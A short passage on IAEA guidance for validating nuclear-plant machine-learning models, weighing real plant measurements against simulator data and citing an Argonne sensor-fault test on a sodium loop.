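The IAEA wants measurements from working plants to be the main data in the final trials, and considers artificial data "not ideal". Choi and Lee's results, which come entirely from a simulator, would not meet that standard. Neither would most tests of accident diagnosis, because few plants have ever had a serious accident. The IAEA allows artificial data if the developer gives a stronger justification and reasonable assurance that the model is not responding to quirks of the simulation. Developers can test sensor faults on real equipment,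 as Argonne did when it added a false 10°C to a thermocouple signal on a running sodium loop.
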